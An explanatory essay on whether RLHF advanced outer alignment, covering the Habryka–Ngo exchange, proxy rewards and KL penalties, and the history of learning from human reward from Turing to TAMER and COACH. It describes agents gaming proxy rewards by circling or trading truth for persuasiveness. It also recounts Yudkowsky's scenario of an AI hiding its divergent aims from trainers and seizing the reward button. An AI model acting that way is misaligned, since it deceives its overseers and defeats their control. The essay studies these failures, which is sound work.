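# Whether reinforcement learning from human feedback was an advance, and how progress in alignment methods is judged

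## The dispute and the terms it uses

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on a reward derived from people's judgements of its behaviour. Its modern form dates from 2017, when researchers used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. OpenAI later applied it to language models, and ChatGPT came out of that work. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) still covers it, alongside newer methods in which a program checks the model's answers.

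People who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people want, disagree about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was a real advance or the oldest idea in reinforcement learning under a new name. Oliver Habryka and Richard Ngo debated these two positions in late 2022, and understanding their arguments requires knowing a few technical terms.

### Rewards, policies and the three steps of RLHF

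A reward function assigns a number to what an agent does. For a program that plays chess, it could be 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The policy is the system in training, seen as a rule for choosing actions, such as which move to make in a given position. Training changes the policy so that the reward goes up.

*A Brief Explainer on the Simplest Form of AI Alignment* (2025) uses chess to distinguish reinforcement learning from supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples. A supervised learner can study positions labelled "win" or "loss" and learn to classify them, but a player has to decide what to do next. Reinforcement learning is for problems of that kind. It maximises the discounted sum of future rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives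 ten moves from now adds about 0.35 to the sum.

A language model fits the same scheme. As Lambert explains, it assigns probabilities to text by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the words so far, and it produces a whole reply by repeating this step. The policy is the model itself, which gives some probability to every possible reply to a prompt, and the reward is a number assigned to the reply.

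Where should that number come from? In chess the rules supply it. For a reply to a question nobody has a formula. Hugging Face's *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)* points out that "good" text depends on the reader and the occasion: a story needs creativity, an informative passage should be truthful, a piece of code has to run. To write all of this down as one mathematical objective looks hopeless. People can often tell a better reply from a worse one all the same, and RLHF builds on that ability in three steps:

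1. Collect judgements. The model produces several outputs for the same prompt, and people say which they prefer.
2. Fit a reward model. This is a second network, trained to predict the judgements. It gives a number to any output, including outputs that no person has looked at.
3. Train the policy on it. Reinforcement learning adjusts the original model so that its outputs get higher numbers from the reward model.

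The middle step, training a reward model, saves labour. People can't rate the millions of outputs in a training run, but they can rate enough to train a reward model, which then scores as many as the run needs. *Fine-Tuning & RL / RLHF*, a short tutorial, puts "enough" at hundreds to thousands of carefully judged examples. Without the middle step, the method is human-delivered reward, in which a person watches the system learn and gives the reward directly, as if by pressing a button. Much of the dispute between Habryka and Ngo is about how far RLHF differs from human-delivered reward.

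### Proxy reward, true reward and outer alignment

The proxy reward is the number that training increases, and the true reward measures what people actually want. In RLHF, the proxy is the reward model's output. It can differ from the true reward because the reward model can mispredict what raters will approve of, and because raters can approve of the wrong thing.

In the comments under Buck Shlegeris's *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”* (2022), Sam Marks, working with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, gave a small worked example of how a proxy can diverge from what people want. Suppose that a model has three abilities. Ability A produces text that is both true and persuasive, B adds only truth, and C adds only persuasiveness. The model divides a fixed budget among them in shares x, y and z that sum to 1. If the abilities deliver a, b and c on average, an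 output scores xa + yb for truth and xa + zc for persuasiveness. People want truth but can only measure persuasiveness, so they use persuasiveness as the proxy.

If a = 3, b = 3 and c = 4, a model that divides its budget equally scores 2 for truth and about 2.3 for persuasiveness, the proxy. Training it on persuasiveness alone moves the whole budget to C, because a unit of budget adds 4 points to persuasiveness when put into C and only 3 when put into A. Persuasiveness rises to 4 and truth falls to 0. If c were 2 instead, the same training would move the whole budget to A, and truth would rise to 3. Leaving the model untrained and selecting its more persuasive outputs would also raise truth, because A contributes to both scores. Whether a proxy is safe to raise therefore depends on how hard and by what means one raises it, and on what the system happens to be good at.

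Marks himself doubted that the example had much to do with the failures people observe in practice. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of modern RLHF, attributed the conflict in it to the fixed budget, which keeps the model from improving on both scores at once. The example still illustrates what the two terms mean well enough.

Outer alignment is the problem of finding a training objective that, if fully optimised, gives what people want. An objective that works well under light training can still fail when fully optimised, as persuasiveness does in the first version of the example. Inner alignment is the separate problem of whether the trained system adopts the objective it was trained on. The question that started the exchange was only about outer alignment.

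### KL divergence

To say how hard training has pushed a policy, one needs some measure of how far the policy has moved. The usual one is KL divergence. For each possible output, take the new probability, divide it by the old one, and take the natural logarithm of the result; then average these logarithms, weighting each output by its new probability:

KL = Σ p_new · ln(p_new / p_old)

The divergence is measured in nats. Suppose a model starts with eight equally likely replies to a prompt, and training makes it always give the same one. That reply's probability rises from 1/8 to 1, a factor of 8, so the divergence is ln 8, or about 2.1 nats. If the model had started with a thousand equally likely replies, the divergence would be ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats.

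Designers also use KL divergence to limit how far training moves a model from its starting point. Most RLHF on language models maximises the reward model's score minus a penalty, which is the KL divergence from the starting model multiplied by a weight λ that the designers choose. As Buck Shlegeris describes the result, the trained policy is the starting model with each output's probability multiplied by e^(r/λ), a factor that grows with the output's reward r, and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

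Suppose one of the eight replies has a reward of 1 and the others have 0. If λ is 1, the best trade-off gives the favoured reply a probability of about 0.28, with a divergence of 0.09 nats. If λ is 0.25, the probability rises to about 0.89 and the divergence to 1.5 nats. As λ approaches zero, the policy gives the favoured reply almost every time, and the divergence approaches its maximum of about 2.1 nats. If λ is very large, the feedback barely changes the policy. λ therefore controls the optimisation pressure. The divergence measures how far the policy has moved, but not whether it has moved towards the true reward or away from it.

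### The exchange between Habryka and Ngo

The dispute began with a question on LessWrong, a discussion forum that many alignment researchers use. The questioner thought RLHF solved perhaps 80% of the outer alignment problem and could not see why the community was so divided over it. Habryka, who runs the forum, replied that RLHF was "just a fancy word for reinforcement learning" and that he did not see how it could count as an advance on outer alignment. Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, disagreed with Habryka.

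Habryka made his case over several comments. Put in order, it comes to this:

1. People have always trained by giving rewards. The term "reinforcement learning" itself comes from animal training, where a person hands out food or punishment, and a reward from a human was among the first that anyone considered for machines.
2. RLHF is a reward button that a person can press, and the method leaves it unspecified when to press it.
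3. A method that leaves open what to reward does not advance outer alignment.
4. Therefore RLHF does not advance outer alignment.

The argument needs the third premise, though Habryka never states it in quite those words. He says that he sees no "principled distinction" between RLHF and other reinforcement learning, and that ten years before, people had used reinforcement learning as the classic example of why outer alignment is a problem. If RLHF is just reinforcement learning, it cannot also be the answer to the problem that reinforcement learning was used to illustrate.

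Ngo asked for sources. He thought it mattered whether the early writers had claimed that nobody can write down a reward function that captures human values, or that nobody can specify rewards correctly by any means. RLHF is at least a candidate answer to the narrower claim, since the designer no longer has to write the function down. Habryka cited two arguments by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk. The first was a response to Bill Hibbard's proposal that an AI could learn human values from examples of smiling people. Yudkowsky objected that even a million examples would not guarantee that the learned concept excludes tiny molecular smiley faces, so an AI that maximised the concept might fill the galaxy with them. In the second, a comment then about ten years old, Yudkowsky discussed a literal reward button, which works until the AI can outwit the people who press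 it. After that, the AI has a reason to turn all available matter into reward-button circuitry. Ngo accepted the references and shifted the argument to what should count as progress.

The word "unspecified" drew a separate objection. Habryka had written that in practice RLHF meant hiring workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, who would think about each task for a few seconds. A researcher who had worked on WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answers questions with the help of web pages, agreed that everything depends on what the humans reward, but called this description of the practice mostly wrong. WebGPT's contractors generally had a degree. They worked from a 17-page manual, had to pass a trial that staff checked by hand, and spent ten minutes on the average comparison, with citations from the model to help them. The researcher estimated that getting this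 quality of feedback, rather than a few seconds of a stranger's attention, took about a third of the project's effort, or about two thirds if the citations were included. He said that getting people to reward the right thing was most of the challenge of RLHF. Habryka withdrew "seconds" and apologised for it. He now described workers with perhaps half an hour of training who thought about each item for a few minutes, and said that the correction did not change his overall answer very much.

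Habryka also allowed that the considerable engineering needed to make reinforcement learning from human judgements work on the largest modern models was "in some sense an advance", though he thought it left the overall dynamics unchanged and had done obvious harm. He granted, too, that RLHF is probably better at avoiding bad outcomes than a reward function hard-coded by a programmer.

Ngo's argument is shorter:

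1. RLHF gives rewards that withstand more optimisation, before they produce unintended outcomes, than earlier reward functions did.
2. How much optimisation a reward withstands is a key metric.
3. Therefore RLHF is progress.

Ngo made the second premise conditional, saying that RLHF counts insofar as we care about this metric. Habryka objected to the word "previous", which Ngo had used to describe the older reward functions. Ngo replied that he meant it literally, since people did reinforcement learning before RLHF. They used handwritten rewards for StarCraft, Go and Atari games, and in more complex environments they used curiosity (a reward for meeting what the agent cannot yet predict) and empowerment (a reward for having influence over its own future). He held that none of these would withstand much optimisation pressure, except in domains so simple that a bad outcome is hard to reach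 anyway. Habryka answered that rewards from people are as old as any of these. He would have understood "other" reward functions, but he thought "previous" made RLHF sound like their successor. He complained, with some heat, of being told repeatedly that the most straightforward form of reinforcement learning he could imagine was novel.

He thought debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, could count as progress even if it left a huge part of the problem unsolved. Ngo expected them both to agree that debate and better forms of RLHF would increase the amount of optimisation that rewards can withstand. The main crux, Ngo wrote, was whether that amount would come anywhere near what rewards will need to withstand "in order to automate most alignment research".

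OpenAI itself had that goal at the time. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* describes a plan combining better RLHF, AI help for the human evaluators, and automated alignment research. Its aim is deliberately modest: to align a system just capable enough to make more progress on alignment than people can, and leave the rest of the problem to that system. Under such a plan, a reward only has to withstand enough optimisation to produce a system that can take over the research.

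### Which premises are historical, which empirical, and which about standards

Old papers and forum posts can settle the historical claims that people have always trained by giving rewards and that alignment writers used reinforcement learning as their stock example of the outer alignment problem. Ngo's first premise is also partly historical, because "earlier" presupposes an order in which the different kinds of reward appeared.

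The rest of that premise can be tested by training policies on different rewards, optimizing each policy more and more strongly, and seeing when the results turn bad. The two men may disagree less here than their tone suggests, since Habryka thought RLHF was probably better than a hard-coded reward. His premise about the button is harder to classify. It can be read as a claim about the definition of RLHF, which does not specify what raters should approve of, or about what companies do when they run it. The dispute over WebGPT was about the practice, and findings about raters' manuals cannot settle a claim about the definition.

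The remaining premises are about standards. Habryka holds that a method has to address what to reward before it can advance outer alignment, while Ngo holds that a key metric is how much optimisation a reward can withstand. Ngo himself wrote that they disagreed on how "principled" a method must be to constitute progress. Another disagreement about standards arose when the person who had asked the question offered the backflip as a small alignment problem that RLHF had solved, since a handwritten reward for backflips works badly. Habryka objected that on this definition every gain in capability solves an alignment problem. His examples were a bigger model, which would solve the "pretend to be Barack Obama" alignment problem, and a robot body, which would solve the alignment problem of folding his towels.

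Ngo's crux is the empirical question of whether rewards of this kind can be made to withstand as much optimisation as automating most alignment research would put them under. The question is awkward because it compares two amounts of optimisation. Neither Ngo nor Habryka gave a figure for either amount.

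## Rewards given by people before deep learning

Habryka's first premise is historical. He added that RLHF had also long been feasible, apart from the engineering for the largest models. But the idea is several decades older than a working method.

### Animal training and Turing's machines

Reinforcement learning took its vocabulary from psychology. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the term "reward" to Edward Thorndike's law of effect and B. F. Skinner's work on operant conditioning, and dates the phrase "reinforcement learning" to the 1960s. The law of effect holds that when an animal is in the same situation again, it tends to repeat an act that brought it satisfaction and to drop one that brought it discomfort.

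Thorndike's experiments fit Habryka's picture less well than one might expect. He shut hungry cats in boxes that opened when the cat pulled a loop or pressed a lever, and left food outside. The cats got out faster over repeated trials. Their success depended on a rule that Thorndike had built into the box, not on a person's judgment, so the puzzle box is a precursor of the handwritten reward at least as much as of the reward button.

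Skinner's boxes released food automatically too. But he also developed shaping, the practice Habryka had in mind, in which a trainer has to judge whether each attempt is good enough to reward. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) defines shaping as reinforcing successively better approximations of the target behaviour. Someone teaching a dog to roll over may at first reward it just for lying down, and later only for lying on its side.

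Alan Turing applied reward and punishment to machines before the term "artificial intelligence" existed. His 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery* described a machine whose table of instructions starts out mostly blank. When the machine reaches a situation the table doesn't cover, it picks an action at random and enters it provisionally. A "pain" signal from the teacher cancels all the provisional entries, and a "pleasure" signal makes them permanent. Turing successfully trained one such machine on paper, but called the technique a little disappointing because it did not much resemble how one teaches a child. The report was not published until the late 1960s.

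Turing returned to the subject in his 1950 paper, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, where he suggested building a machine with the mind of a child and educating it, partly through rewards and punishments. He wrote that he had taught one such machine a few things, but that his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. He also noted that if a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, their number limits how much information the pupil can receive. His example was a child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, and who would be very sore by the end if every wrong guess brought a blow. He therefore wanted other ways to instruct the machine as well.

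### Cobot and Sophie

Around 2000, Cobot became the first learning program to collect rewards from a large number of ordinary users. It ran in LambdaMOO, a text-based online world where people talk and act in shared rooms. Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2001), in *Cobot*, gave it nine actions, including staying silent, introducing two users to each other, commenting on the mood of the room and starting a "roll call", a local word game. It chose one every few minutes. Any user could type a command to reward or punish it, and a hug or a spank counted as a weaker signal.

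Over five months Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, about one for every twenty actions. Turing's limit already applied, since 218 of the users gave feedback 20 times or fewer, and for most people Cobot learned hardly any preference. It did learn from the few who persisted. User M, who gave the most feedback (594 times), liked roll calls, and the policy Cobot learned for User M chose them with probability 0.99.

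Meanwhile the average reward went down. This would mean failure in an ordinary reinforcement learning experiment, but Isbell and colleagues argued that it did not here. Unlike a game score, the reward depended on users' continued interest. Users got bored with things they had once enjoyed, and they saw no need to keep praising Cobot once it behaved as they wished. User M and another devoted trainer both gave feedback less often as Cobot learned what they liked.

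Thomaz and Breazeal, at MIT, then studied how people give rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), they had people train Sophie, a simulated robot in a virtual kitchen, through a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The algorithm treats every reward as feedback on what the robot has just done, but people also used rewards to steer what it would do next. A trainer who wants Sophie to pick up a bowl may give a reward while the robot is facing the bowl, to encourage it, and the algorithm then credits whatever Sophie did a moment before. Thomaz and Breazeal gave people a separate way to offer guidance, and in a second study the robot learned significantly better on several measures. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal's *Experiments in socially guided machine learning* adds that people change how they teach as they form a mental model of the learner.

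### TAMER: a model of the trainer

Knox and Stone concluded that human reward is a different kind of signal and needs a different kind of learner. Their method, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), fits a model Ĥ(s, a) that predicts how much the trainer will reward action a in situation s. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted reward. It does not add up future rewards, because a person who praises a move has presumably already considered where it will lead. Learning from human reward thus becomes supervised learning, with the trainer's key presses as the labels.

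People take time to react, so in a fast task the agent takes several actions before the trainer can respond to the first. TAMER therefore spreads each reward over the agent's recent actions, in proportion to the probability that the trainer was reacting to each one, and gives no credit to actions taken less than 0.2 seconds before the reward.

Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris, and nineteen trained them on Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to climb one. At least a quarter of the trainers for each task could not program. They pressed one key to reward the agent and another to punish it. Knox and Stone told the Tetris trainers to expect about ten minutes of practice and fifteen of training. By the third game, the Tetris agents cleared 65.89 lines on average. A method that learned from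 the game score instead cleared about 5 lines at that stage and took 120 games to reach 50.

The best automatic methods far outperformed TAMER in the long run. A genetic algorithm learned nothing for 500 games, but after 3,000 games it cleared more than 586,000 lines per game. Most human trainers stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent further. On Mountain Car, TAMER agents did better than a well-tuned automatic learner for the first five attempts and about equally well afterwards.

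TAMER's Ĥ is a learned model of a person's judgements, and it came eight years before Christiano and colleagues used one to train their backflipping robot. The reward model as such therefore predates 2017, although Ĥ was a simple linear model, and the agent used its predictions directly instead of running reinforcement learning on them.

### Why an agent circles for praise

A robot with two positions, A and B, is enough to show the difficulty of running ordinary reinforcement learning on human reward. An exit next to B ends the exercise. The trainer rewards every step from A to B with +1 because it leads towards the exit. She ought to punish the step back from B to A with −1, but she is kind and does so only half the time, so the average reward for that step is −0.5. She gives +10 for leaving through the exit.

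A round trip from B to A and back therefore earns −0.5 + 1 = 0.5. If the agent doesn't discount future reward (γ = 1), it will never leave, whether leaving earns 10 or 1,000. Another round trip always adds 0.5, and the reward for leaving will still be available afterwards.

Discounting helps only if it is steep enough. The value at B of circling forever is

V = (−0.5 + γ) / (1 − γ²)

With γ at 0.99, circling is worth about 24.6, more than the 10 for leaving, so the robot circles. With γ at 0.9, circling is worth only about 2.1, and the robot leaves. With γ at 0, only the immediate rewards count, −0.5 for circling and 10 for leaving, so the robot also leaves. The robot switches from leaving to circling at a γ of about 0.976.

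Knox and Stone named this the positive circuits problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (2012). It depends on trainers giving more reward than punishment, and most do. In the first quarter of the sessions with Sophie, when the robot was generally at its worst, 16 of 18 people gave more rewards than punishments. Of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents, 45 gave more reward than punishment in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines in a game gave more reward than punishment.

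To see how much harm this does, Knox and Stone took the models of 19 Mountain Car trainers, all of which had worked well under TAMER, and used each as the reward for a reinforcement learning algorithm. All 19 at γ = 1, and 18 at γ = 0.99, produced the worst performance possible, with the car never reaching the top within the allotted 400 steps. Knox and Stone watched the cars that learned from five of the models at γ = 1, and every one was moving in a loop. Often the car performed well early in training and then got worse. With every model, the car collected more predicted reward, which the present dispute would call the proxy reward, at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, even though its true reward fell.

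The trainers in that experiment had taught an agent that maximized only immediate reward, and they might have pressed the keys differently for one that maximized future reward too. So Knox and Stone ran another experiment, in which 42 people each trained a robot in a small maze at one of five values of γ. The trainers adapted somewhat. One, at γ = 0.9, reported that only the punishment key seemed to work. Success still fell at each higher value of γ, and 35 of the 42 resulting reward models contained at least one loop that gave the robot a net positive reward.

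Earlier researchers had been avoiding the problem without quite noticing it. Knox and Stone found that all of them had discounted the future unusually steeply, with a γ of 0.7 for Cobot and 0.75 for Sophie. TAMER sets γ to 0, so its agent considers only the next reward. Such an agent can learn what the trainer wants it to do at each point, but it cannot learn the goal and then find a better route to it than the trainer knows.

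Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, later recovered some of that ability by letting the task continue after the agent reached the goal. If the exit in the example leads straight back to A, each lap through it earns 11 points in two steps, so circling between A and B for half a point is no longer the better choice. With this change they could train agents that looked far ahead, which they describe as the first success of its kind with human reward. However, generous trainers caused problems again when the agent updated its estimates mostly for situations close to its current one, as it would have to in a large and complicated world.

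### Feedback that depends on the learner's skill

A designer can allow for people's bias towards generosity if it stays constant, but people's standards change. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this with a virtual dog. People on Mechanical Turk had to train the dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. The researchers told each person that the dog was already either "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, but it was actually following a script. The dog behaved as described for two rounds. In the third, every dog took the same route, which avoided the green squares but was longer than necessary.

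After each step, people set a slider between −50, for scolding and a mild electric shock, and +50, for praise and treats. The first step of the third round was the same in all three groups and happened in the same place, but on average people rewarded it if they had seen the dog behave worse earlier and punished it if they had not. The "bad" dogs got +9.8 on average, the "alright" dogs −18.3 and the "good" dogs −10.8. MacGlashan and colleagues do not state how many people took part, but the difference between the "bad" dogs and each of the other groups was statistically significant.

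This breaks an assumption of standard reinforcement learning, in which an act in a given situation has one reward and keeps it. MacGlashan and colleagues proposed to read human feedback as an estimate of the advantage, a quantity that compares an act with what the agent usually does:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the total future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s, and V is the total to expect if the agent behaves as usual. Suppose walking through the green squares is worth 0, the detour 5 and the shortest path 10. For a dog that always walks through the green, V is 0 and the detour has an advantage of +5. If the dog takes the detour half the time, V rises to 2.5 and the advantage shrinks to 2.5. For a dog that always takes the shortest path, the detour's advantage is −5. A trainer who thinks this way would probably praise the detour less as the dog improves, and eventually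 criticize it.

The experiment fits this account only roughly. A dog that already takes the detour every time should get feedback of about zero for taking it again, but those dogs got the harshest average feedback, perhaps because people punish a failure to improve.

Knox and Stone had suspected in 2009 that trainers raise their standards, and they chose a learner for TAMER that could adapt as the trainer's feedback changed. But adapting in this way can make the agent abandon the right behaviour even when the trainer praises it. Suppose that TAMER's reward estimates are 5 for staying still, which is what the trainer wants, and 4 for moving forward. The robot stays still, and the trainer, by now fairly satisfied, gives it a single +1. The estimate for staying still drops towards 1, and once it falls below 4, the robot drives off. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this effect reliably on a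 real robot.

Their own algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), keeps no estimate of reward that praise could lower. It changes the policy directly:

Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers in the policy π, α is the size of the learning step and f is the trainer's feedback. The formula makes the latest act more probable if f is positive and less probable if it is negative, by an amount that grows with the size of f. Weak praise still strengthens a behaviour, and no feedback leaves it unchanged. The trainer can therefore stop once she is satisfied, as Cobot's users did, and the agent keeps what it has learned. In its basic form the rule also handles the two-position robot, because every scolding makes the step back less likely, however much praise the next step forward brings.

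MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach five behaviours to a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. The behaviours included following a ball, backing away from it, and going back and forth between the ball and a cylinder. Each took less than two minutes to teach. TAMER learned three of the five but failed at the two that the trainer taught in stages. The evidence is thin, because the only trainer was one of the paper's co-authors. The word "convergent" in COACH's name also needed qualifying. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can settle on worse behaviour than it should when trainers give feedback as reward, as advantage or as a comment on the policy, and proposed a variant that they proved to converge for all three.

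### Comparisons in place of scores

TAMER and COACH both need someone to watch the agent and score its actions as they happen. In 2011, Akrour and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues independently proposed inferring the agent's goal from comparisons instead, either between behaviours or between actions in the same situation. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, credit them with introducing this approach, called preference-based reinforcement learning.

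In Akrour's version, a robot demonstrates a way of behaving and an expert ranks it against earlier demonstrations. The algorithm uses these rankings to estimate how good any policy is, uses the estimate to find a promising new policy, and shows that to the expert. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012) shortened the demonstrations. Their expert saw two brief runs from the same starting point and said which was better. The algorithm chose the pairs to learn as much as possible from each answer. In their experiments, a program stood in for the expert.

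Comparisons avoid much of the trouble with the button. A generous rater and a stern one who agree on the order of two behaviours give the same answer, so their generosity doesn't affect the data. The rater's expectations of the agent also matter less, because she judges the two behaviours against each other. A rater who sees one clip of the robot circling between A and B and another of it leaving by the exit can choose the second. With the button, she could only reward or punish one step at a time, without seeing the overall behaviour the steps would produce.

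The rater also doesn't have to keep up with the agent. Kaufmann and colleagues restrict their survey to methods in which the agent need not wait for the person and the person need not always be present, which they regard as the key to making such methods practical. Comparisons have the drawback Turing pointed out. A choice between two clips conveys at most one bit, so it does not reveal whether the better clip was slightly or vastly better.

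The survey also bears on Habryka's complaint about fancy words. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, modern RLHF descends from preference-based reinforcement learning. Christiano and colleagues used that older term in 2017, and "RLHF" came into use some years later, at first for the same concept. The name did change, but it was the name of a method about six years old at the time of the backflip, not of the reward button. Usage has since blurred the distinction. The survey's own definition of RLHF is broad enough to include numerical scores from a person, so it also covers Cobot.

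### Hibbard's proposal and Yudkowsky's replies

While engineers were still working out how machines could learn from human reward, alignment writers were asking what would happen if the method worked too well. In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed a way to make superintelligent machines care about people. He suggested first building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language, then hard-wiring the result into more powerful machines as their basic values. Human happiness would reinforce the powerful machines' behaviour, and unhappiness would discourage it.

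Hibbard's design is close to that of RLHF, in which a learned model of human reactions supplies the reward for training something stronger. The main difference is that Hibbard's model detects people's mood, whereas in RLHF people judge particular outputs. Habryka thought the two were about equally robust.

Yudkowsky raised his objection about molecular smiley faces in response to this proposal. Hibbard replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than a human, and that no human would mistake a molecular pattern for a happy person. Yudkowsky then described the problem as one of learning from examples. In his example, a program is shown five pictures and told that only the two of people smiling are positive cases. He suggested calling what it learns by a meaningless label such as G0034 rather than "happiness", because many different concepts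 fit the same examples.

Hibbard's reply partly answers that argument, since better data and better learners do narrow the range of concepts that fit the data. It does not answer Yudkowsky's further point that smiling faces are the wrong target, however accurately the machine recognises them. Even if the recogniser excluded every fake, a machine that maximised its output would fill the galaxy with as many real smiling faces as the available matter allowed.

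His later remark about the reward button adds a middle stage to the story, when the AI can outwit its trainers but can't yet take over the button. During this stage, it has a reason to hide how far its aims differ from theirs, so it would tell them that the button had made it moral, just as their theory predicted. If that is right, success with weak systems is poor evidence that the method will work on strong ones.

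None of the early systems could test that claim, because a car in a two-dimensional simulation has nothing to conceal. They are relevant to the simpler part of the warning, though. Maximising a model of human approval ruined the performance of Knox and Stone's cars, even though the cars were neither intelligent nor deceptive.

### What the history does for each side

In his premise, Habryka called human reward both the oldest idea in the book and one of the very first classes of reward that anyone considered. Turing's 1948 machine supports the second wording. The first is slightly overstated, because Thorndike's latch came earlier. The difference hardly matters for the argument with Ngo, whose phrase "previous reward functions" is wrong if it means that rewards from people came later than the others.

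It is harder to defend Habryka's description of RLHF as the most straightforward application of reinforcement learning he could imagine. When researchers tried the straightforward application, they got a car that drove in circles, and much of the work between Cobot and COACH went into finding out why and what to do about it. Even then, the successes came on small problems for which the designers had already chosen what the agent should pay attention to. MacGlashan and colleagues, for example, hand-built the features that gave their TurtleBot the ball's location, rather than having it learn from raw camera images. Even if the idea is as old as the computer, that doesn't mean anyone had a method for using it on a large system.

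Habryka can answer that all these repairs concern how to interpret the trainer's signals, not what the trainer should praise. That is true, and Knox and Stone present it as a virtue of TAMER that the trainer alone determines which policy is best. But the method can still bear on outer alignment. The 19 Mountain Car models came from key presses that people had already made, so their decisions about when to give reward were fixed. With the same presses, fully optimising the sum of all future reward gave the worst possible result, while fully optimising only the next reward produced a car that climbed the hill.

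## Rewards without a human judge: handwritten, curiosity and empowerment

Agents have also gone round in circles for rewards that no human judge gave. In 1998 a simulated bicycle circled to collect a bonus its programmers had written, and in 2016 a boat in a racing game circled to collect points. Both rewards are among the "previous" reward functions that Ngo thought too weak to withstand much optimisation outside very simple domains. But handwritten rewards, curiosity and empowerment fail in quite different ways, and some handwritten rewards hardly fail at all.

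### Game scores and wins

An Atari game keeps a score, and a game of Go or StarCraft II ends with a winner and a loser. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) write in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that games suit research because this makes progress easy to measure. A Go or chess program can train on wins and losses alone.

The reward for winning at Go remains accurate however strongly a program is optimised for it, because the rules define winning and so the proxy reward and the true reward are the same. It can also lead to play that human judges would have discouraged. Leike and colleagues mention a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that no human would have recommended and that turned the game in its favour. Raters who judged single moves might well have trained the program not to play it.

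Ngo's exception for simple domains partly covers this case. Go is a complex game, but a program that can only place stones on a board can't do harm.

Few tasks outside games come with such a rule. Leike and colleagues point out that when the task is answering emails or running a business, the objective exists only in the intentions of the person who wants the work done. Researchers have often used a formula instead. BLEU, for example, scores a machine translation by comparing it with human translations, and other formulas score computer-generated images. Leike and colleagues call these measures poor proxies that produce degenerate results when a system optimises them directly.

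### The bicycle and its bonus

Even a correct reward may come too rarely to learn from. An agent learning to ride a bicycle to a distant goal will almost never get there by accident, so if it is rewarded only for arriving, it learns almost nothing at first. Designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, a programmed version of Skinner's shaping.

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes an agent that had to keep a bicycle upright while riding it to a goal. The first experiments rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it was rewarded for the part of each lap that headed towards the goal and not penalised for the rest.

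Klassen's (2016) lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* illustrates the problem with a small numerical example. A bicycle starts at the first of four positions in a row, with the goal just beyond the last. Each step between positions gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. The direct ride takes three steps to the last position and then reaches the goal, for a total reward of −3 + 100 = 97.

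If each forward step also earns a bonus of 3, the direct ride earns 106. But a step forward now earns 2 and a step back still loses only 1, so going forward and back earns 1 and leaves the bicycle where it was. Another such detour always raises the total, so the best policy never arrives. The kind trainer in the two-position example created the same loop.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids the problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might express how close it is to the goal. A move from state s to state s′ then earns

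F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In Klassen's example, the four positions can have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still earns a bonus of 3, but a step back now loses an extra 3. Over a detour forward and back, the bonus and the extra loss cancel out, leaving the same loss of 2 from step penalties as without bonuses.

The bonuses along a whole route show why this works in general. The first two, with the second discounted, are

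γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) and γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels, as does the matching term at every later state. If the route goes on forever and γ is below 1, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on where the agent started. The bonus therefore shifts every policy's total by the same amount and can't change which policy is best. In the undiscounted example, every route that arrives collects 9 in bonuses, however many detours it takes. Klassen adds that the bonus also preserves the ranking of the other policies, so a policy that is nearly optimal with the bonus is nearly optimal without it.

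Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent that receives these bonuses makes the same updates throughout learning as an agent that receives none but starts with the potentials built into its initial value estimates. The bonus amounts to an initial guess about which states are good, which experience later corrects.

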